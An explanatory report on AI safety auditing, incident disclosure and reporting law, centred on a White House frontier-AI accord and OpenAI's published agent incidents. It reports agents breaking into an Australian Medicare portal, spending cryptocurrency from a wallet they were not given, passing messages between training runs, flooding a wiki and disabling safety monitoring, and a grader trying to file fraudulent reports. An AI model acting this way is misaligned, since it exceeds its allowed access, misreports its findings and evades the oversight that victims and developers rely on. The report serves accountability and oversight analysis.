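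The signed document has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four commitments. Each company promises to:

1. Put in place "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says that models must not hack into systems.
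2. Give an internal team the power to make sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. Work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee this work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The accord set no dates. Administration officials met the companies again, and on 3 December the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

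| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee, which will check compliance |

The timetable does not name any auditors. Companies must announce the roadmap, but they only have to hire an auditor, so a company could meet the deadline without publicly naming the one it chose. The timetable also sets no deadline for auditors to finish any work. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the first board meeting, which is enough for a quick AAL-1 audit but not for AAL-2. For most of that month, the auditor might also have no agreed standards to audit against, because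 those aren't due until the end of January.

The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord to reporters as a start.

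The accord is still easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023, because whether a company has an outside auditor on 31 December is a yes-or-no question. The board committee could matter too, since managers responsible for a problem can easily ignore an auditor who reports only to them. But companies were already doing some of this or had promised to, as Rugaber and colleagues point out, so if a company has an internal team in January, that won't show that the accord caused it.

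The accord's undefined terms matter more than its dates. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of the assessment firm Schellman complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, such as a year-long audit inside the company and a reading of a few policies that the auditor had helped to write.

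Another weakness of the third commitment is that the company decides what its controls are meant to do, and the auditor only has to check whether they do it. If a developer's control is to review its models' activity once a month, an auditor can truthfully report that the control works, even though an agent could do a lot of damage between reviews. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also judge controls against outside standards.

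The accord also focuses on what models might do to the world. Its wording about areas "like" cybersecurity is open-ended, but the first commitment is about monitoring models and doesn't mention stolen weights or customer data. A company could probably satisfy its auditor without showing who can read the weights. A customer who hears that a developer has "passed its White House audit" should ask whether the audit covered information security.

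### Who pays, and who is independent

Developers who choose and pay their own auditors create the same conflict of interest that companies do with SOC 2 reports. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They say that payment must never depend on the result, but they don't consider that enough, because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. They wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. One way to do this would be a fund that all frontier developers pay into, with an outside body choosing the auditor.

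Financial auditing often limits the share of a firm's fees that may come from one client to 10% or 15%. This limit is hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few clients. A specialist firm whose only clients were the accord's six signatories, all paying equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15% and more than ten to stay below 10%. A large accounting firm could easily meet either limit, but it probably employs fewer people who know how to attack a model.

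Brundage and colleagues suggest mixed teams for this reason, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole report and specialists who handle parts of it. Many of the best specialists used to work for the companies they would audit, and some still own shares in them. Under the proposal, a lead auditor couldn't own shares directly in the company. A former employee could still take on a narrow technical task after disclosing any shares, which seems a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce. A weak lead auditor might simply pass on the conclusions of a specialist with a conflict of interest, so the lead auditor should have to sign the findings personally.

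Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. These demands are sensible, and the Delve allegations show why a licence to sign reports isn't enough. But Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter entry rules would probably bring it customers and keep out cheaper rivals. The *Fortune* article discloses this, though a reader who sees only a quotation from it may not know.

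The January proposal has a similar problem. Its contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work if audits became routine. Contributors don't necessarily endorse every part of the paper. Still, this interest is a reason to be careful with its claims about how much auditing the world needs. The interest matters less for the paper's account of what an auditor can't see at AAL-1, because a firm that wanted easy sales would be unlikely to publicize the limits of its cheapest audit.

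### Secrecy, audit fatigue and capture

Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets, especially auditors who also work for competitors. Other industries handle this by having auditors work in a locked room on the company's premises, use computers that the company monitors, or split the work so that no one person sees everything. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have tried running tests inside protected hardware to keep both sides' secrets, but so far only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

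Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them and make the test worthless. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on the questions without permission. They also want auditors to assume the worst, and say so, when a company withholds something without a good reason. If a report left out the withheld material without mentioning it, readers could not distinguish the company from one with nothing to hide.

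They propose that the board receive the full report, regulators receive it in some cases, and the public get a shorter version with the scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and the final record would include its objections. This protects the company from an auditor's mistakes without giving it final approval of the text. Under the accord's four commitments, the auditor's reports go to the board committee, and customers have no right to see even a summary.

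Companies also complain of audit fatigue, where staff spend weeks answering similar questions from different assessors. Tired staff give careless answers, so too many audits can produce worse evidence than a few good ones. Small developers suffer most, and Desai concedes that a process too expensive for them would leave gaps in the market. One thorough audit that many customers, insurers and agencies accept would reduce the burden, as SOC 2 reports do for ordinary security. The companies that volunteer first still bear a cost that less careful competitors avoid.

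The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, takes a narrower view of outside assessment. The practices it published in 2025 treat assessment mainly as a supplement to a company's internal work, useful for confirming a particular result or supplying expertise the company lacks. This makes sense for a specialised question, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, because a biologist can contribute a lot without examining how the company is governed. But a developer that decides which results need confirming can leave out the area where it is weakest, in which case the public will see only favourable results.

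Capture is harder to prevent than leaks or fatigue. An auditor that spends years inside one company, as AAL-3 requires, gets to know its systems well but may come to share its assumptions. Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body read the unredacted reports, inspect the auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation if necessary. They prefer private auditors under public supervision to a government audit service, partly because governments struggle to hire enough experts and partly to avoid giving a single institution control of all AI oversight. They model this body on the regulator that supervises auditors of American public companies. BF Borgers operated for years under that regulator, so supervision reduces the risk of bad audits but doesn't remove it.

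Some critics of the accord doubt that voluntary audits can work at all. Rugaber and colleagues quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. Neither has an obvious commercial interest in selling audits. Pascal goes too far in dismissing all other measures, since outside testers have already found flaws that developers fixed before release. But those developers had agreed to the tests, and the accord lets a company that dislikes its auditor's findings hire a different auditor the next year.

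## How failures come to light and what the law requires

A developer can replace an auditor it dislikes, but it can't control which weaknesses a thief or a misbehaving AI agent will expose. Failures often begin outside an audit's scope. For example, in 2026 an OpenAI research agent broke into an Australian government website. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so an audit of the public products would have missed it.

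A real failure also tests things that are hard to stage, such as whether staff notice a break-in and how soon they tell the people affected. But a single failure doesn't show how often the controls work.

### How outsiders find out

Someone who finds a security flaw usually reports it privately to the company, which confirms it, fixes it and then publishes a notice. Many flaws also get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue. Vulnerability reports are unusually good evidence because the finder keeps a dated copy and other people can often reproduce the flaw. However, they only show that the flaw existed, and don't establish whether anyone exploited it.

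A bounty attracts more reports, but a lack of reports proves little unless the company says how many people looked, what they were allowed to attack and how much it pays. The CVE catalogue also leaves out much of what can go wrong with AI. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* sets an aim of acknowledging reports within three business days, but it excludes jailbreaks and other flaws in a model's behaviour. Those go through separate channels, so buyers can't learn about jailbreaks by counting OpenAI's CVE entries.

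**Company disclosures.** The company has the most detailed records, but it also decides what to publish and when.

A customer sees only its own account but may notice trouble before the vendor does. An engineer at FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because his computer froze. A confidentiality clause can stop a customer from warning others.

Journalists and outside researchers can bring to light failures that a developer has not disclosed. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers used the wiki's edit history to rebuild deleted pages. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*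 (MacDonald, 2026) notes that Reuters also covered the incident and that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

OpenAI admitted the omission a day after the researchers' report. The company wrote in a post, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*, that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents. It published its reporting framework 11 days later. OpenAI may already have been working on the framework, but the timing suggests that the exposure at least sped it up.

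Employees can report problems that outsiders can't see, if they trust the company not to punish them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers AI safety concerns and retaliation, and asks people to speak up even when they aren't sure something is misconduct. It tells contract workers to go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. That could delay a warning, since the employer may not want to upset a large client.

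### What a low count of incidents means

The number of incidents a vendor publishes is the number that happened, multiplied by the share it detected and the share of those it disclosed. Suppose one vendor has 100 incidents in a year, detects 20 and publishes 10. Another has 15, detects 12 and publishes all 12. The first vendor publishes fewer incidents even though its security is far worse.

Comparing two independent searches gives a rough idea of how many incidents a company missed. Say a vendor's own monitoring found 12 incidents, outside researchers found 6, and 3 were on both lists. The vendor caught half of what the outsiders found, so it probably caught about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 24. The true number is higher if some incidents are hard for everyone to find.

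Three intervals are more useful than the count:

- **Time to detect** runs from the start of the incident to the moment somebody at the company noticed it.
- **Time to fix** runs from detection until the company has closed the weakness and tested the repair.
- **Time to tell** runs from detection until the people affected receive a warning they can act on.

Companies should publish their longest detection times as well as the average, because an average over dozens of quickly detected incidents can obscure one that went unnoticed for a year. Even then, the figures leave out incidents that nobody found. A company that searches its old logs will find old incidents, which will raise its average time to detect and make its figures look worse than those of a company that never searches.

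### OpenAI's published incidents

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 incidents on a page it created after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The four newest entries dated from June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. Forlini dates the earliest of the 19 to January, but *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one from October 2025.

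The next table covers four of these incidents and the wiki posts.

| Incident | Claim it tests | Record behind the public account |
|---|---|---|
| An agent bypassed access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website | Automated graders catch misconduct during training | The agent's written reasoning and the grader's marks, both held by OpenAI |
| An agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that testers hadn't given it | Agents use only the access they receive | The agent's written reasoning, held by OpenAI |
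| Agents used an internal software store to pass messages between separate training runs | Training environments are isolated | OpenAI's own account |
| An automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found | AI reviewers report honestly | OpenAI's own account |
| Agents filled the German wiki with posts | OpenAI tells the public about significant incidents | The wiki's edit history, which OpenAI didn't control |

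In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the agent's answers wrong and others right, so the agent may have learned that breaking in is sometimes rewarded. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access during training and testing and extended its monitoring to all such activity, which suggests that the monitoring had gaps before. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) covers October disclosures in which agents weakened OpenAI's own safety monitoring. These incidents test the claim that monitoring stays on, and the public account of them comes from OpenAI.

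In the hospital and wallet cases, the agents had questioned in writing whether their actions were ethical or permitted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on what investigators need, treats such written reasoning as one source that can help identify a cause. It recommends that developers keep information about causes and hand it over on request. Written reasoning is incomplete evidence, because a model doesn't always write down what drove its choice.

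OpenAI searched billions of old training and test runs, and a company that hadn't searched would have had less to publish, so the 19 incidents don't show that OpenAI is less secure than its competitors. OpenAI also took two months or more to discover several of the June incidents. Some from the autumn may still be undiscovered, so the small number of incidents from after June isn't clear evidence of improvement.

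Security experts told Axios that basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen of OpenAI partly agreed, blaming both missing controls and models that improved faster than the company expected. The experts' explanation matters more to a customer, because a company can put basic controls in place before it knows how capable its next model will be.

### The Medicare portal breach

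In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November, the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used to build a timeline. All dates are Australian.

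| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after searching old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
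| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticises OpenAI in public | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and then at least 29 more to tell the victim. The slow detection suggests its monitoring was poor, but the delay in notification is harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew what its agent had done.

OpenAI also chose a poor way to tell the government. It reported a "security vulnerability" by emailing a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day, though it did offer a briefing and supporting evidence. In its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI had promised to be cooperative when reporting flaws in other organisations' software. Such an email suits a researcher who has spotted a flaw, but OpenAI's agent had already exploited this one.

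The documents also help with a dispute about whether the agent wrote files to an internal server, as Albanese said it had. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) examined the claim on 24 September and found that OpenAI's published account didn't confirm it. But OpenAI had told Services Australia by email two weeks earlier that the model could "create and read back a small test file", so the government had a fuller account than the public did.

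OpenAI and Services Australia both say they have found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. How reassuring this is depends on how complete their logs were.

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable". White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* describes an apology to members of parliament from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures, though well designed for malicious attacks, weren't built to recognise an incident like this one.

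### Would OpenAI's new framework have helped?

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia. Any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which will generally include those involving other organisations, have a longer timeline.

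The Medicare breach would almost certainly have gone on the slower track, for which Fried and Sabin give no deadline. OpenAI has good reason to be slower with these cases, since publishing details before the victim has fixed the flaw would help attackers. Services Australia had confirmed the vulnerability only the day before OpenAI released the framework. But the reason for delaying publication doesn't apply to a private warning. A more useful promise would be to contact the victim within 24 hours of discovering a break-in, through a named person who confirms receipt.

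The PM&C review recommended that Australia consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that accepting them created no duty and set no start date. Australia may legislate in 2027.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead a model. The systems must also record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days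 for a death and two days for a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Incident reporting depends on the same high-risk classification, so in practice it is delayed too. A vendor that advertises compliance with these rules today can only mean that it has prepared for them, because they don't bind it yet. Pellmore's email assistant probably isn't high-risk.

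Different rules already apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them against attacks, protect the models and the machines that hold them, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

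A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the law. Its safety and security chapter requires developers to state which attackers their defences should stop, including outside criminals and insiders. Developers are also expected to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. Checking that register against the machines themselves would reveal a copy forgotten on a researcher's laptop. Anthropic has signed the code, though it admits that it can't yet stop sophisticated insiders.

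The code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, within five days. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed the whole code, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has signed none of it. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must find another way to show that it does.

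The AI Office receives each signatory's safety framework and its reports on individual models, and must protect any trade secrets they contain. The public gets summaries at most. A company that builds a product on another developer's model is entitled to documentation of what the model can do and where it fails, but not to the developer's access logs or incident reports. Pellmore therefore can't use the Act to find out who can read its supplier's weights.

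### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements follow on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must report any vulnerability in their product that an attacker is actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the product's security:

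1. They send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it.
2. They send a fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. They send a final report within 14 days of having a fix for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

The reports go to a national cyber-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also notify affected users and explain how they can protect themselves.

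The law probably covers any app or plug-in that Pellmore sells for customers to install, along with the remote services it needs to work. It probably doesn't cover an assistant that customers use only through a website. Two vendors of nearly identical assistants could therefore have different legal duties.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain in it how they protect unreleased weights. They may redact secrets, but they must explain why and keep the unredacted text for five years.

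OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on security, critical safety incidents and external reporting. It uses both the EU's term "systemic risk" and California's "critical safety incident", so OpenAI apparently uses a single document for both jurisdictions.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a thief could copy a model undetected for months and the developer might never have to file a report. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

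The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but from 2027 the state will publish anonymised yearly summaries. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53. The largest difference in incident reporting is the deadline, which is 72 hours under the RAISE Act and 15 days under SB 53. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

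Courts could still strike down both state laws, or Congress could override them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main deadline for reports | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days, less for the worst cases | National authorities |
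| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force and enforceable | Without undue delay; five days for security breaches under the code | AI Office |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force | 24 hours, then 72 | National response team and ENISA; users get a warning |
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |

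None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia sooner. The agent wasn't a product on sale, and nobody was hurt. The EU code comes closest because it covers cyberattacks involving a signatory's model, but OpenAI would have reported to the AI Office in Brussels. These laws mostly require companies to inform regulators. Apart from the warning to users that the Cyber Resilience Act requires, victims depend on the regulator or the company to tell them.

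### When a company lies about its security

Under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A precise promise, such as Pellmore's promise to delete prompts after 30 days, is much easier to challenge than a vague one.

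Customers can't sue under Section 5, though many state laws let them bring similar cases. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 either, but it can obtain an order, which often lasts 20 years. In data-security cases, the order commonly requires an outside assessment every two years, which is sent to the commission. Breaking the order can lead to large fines.

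The False Claims Act covers companies that knowingly make false claims for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive can't escape liability by refusing to read a bad audit. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee or other insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of the proceeds, which gives staff a strong financial reason to report false claims.

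MORSECORP, a US defence contractor, settled such a case for $4.6 million in March 2025. Its contracts required it to follow a NIST security standard and to report a compliance score to the Defense Department, on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021 it reported 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated a score of −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the reported score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

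The government didn't need to show that anyone had stolen data. The consultant's result was crucial because it proved what the company knew and when. The same logic would apply to an AI vendor that hid a failed penetration test from a federal agency it sold to, if the agency's decision to pay depended on the result. It wouldn't help a private customer, whose best protection is usually the contract.

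### What a customer can put in the contract

The law firm that is considering Pellmore's assistant could ask for these terms:

| Term | What the law firm gets |
|---|---|
| Pellmore warns a named contact within 48 hours of reasonably suspecting an incident, including one caused by an AI agent or a subcontractor | A dated notice, before anyone is sure what happened |
| Pellmore keeps activity logs, without message text, for 12 months and supplies the firm's entries within five days | A way to check Pellmore's account without breaking the 30-day deletion promise |
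| Pellmore guarantees specific statements about deletion, training and access | A claim for breach of contract if one is false |
| Pellmore supplies its full SOC 2 report and the summary of each penetration test every year | Evidence from before any failure |
| After a serious incident, an investigator acceptable to both sides examines the records | Findings that Pellmore didn't write alone |
| The usual limit on damages doesn't apply to false security statements, and Pellmore carries insurance | A realistic chance of payment from a small company |

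The 48 hours should start when the vendor first suspects an incident, because confirming one can take weeks. Pellmore also needs matching terms from the developer that hosts its model. If the developer can wait 30 days to report a breach, Pellmore may be unable to give the law firm a useful warning.

A small customer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it can still ask for the notice period and the list of subcontractors before signing. It can also keep a dated copy of every security claim on the vendor's website, so that it has a record of what the vendor promised if the vendor later rewrites the page.
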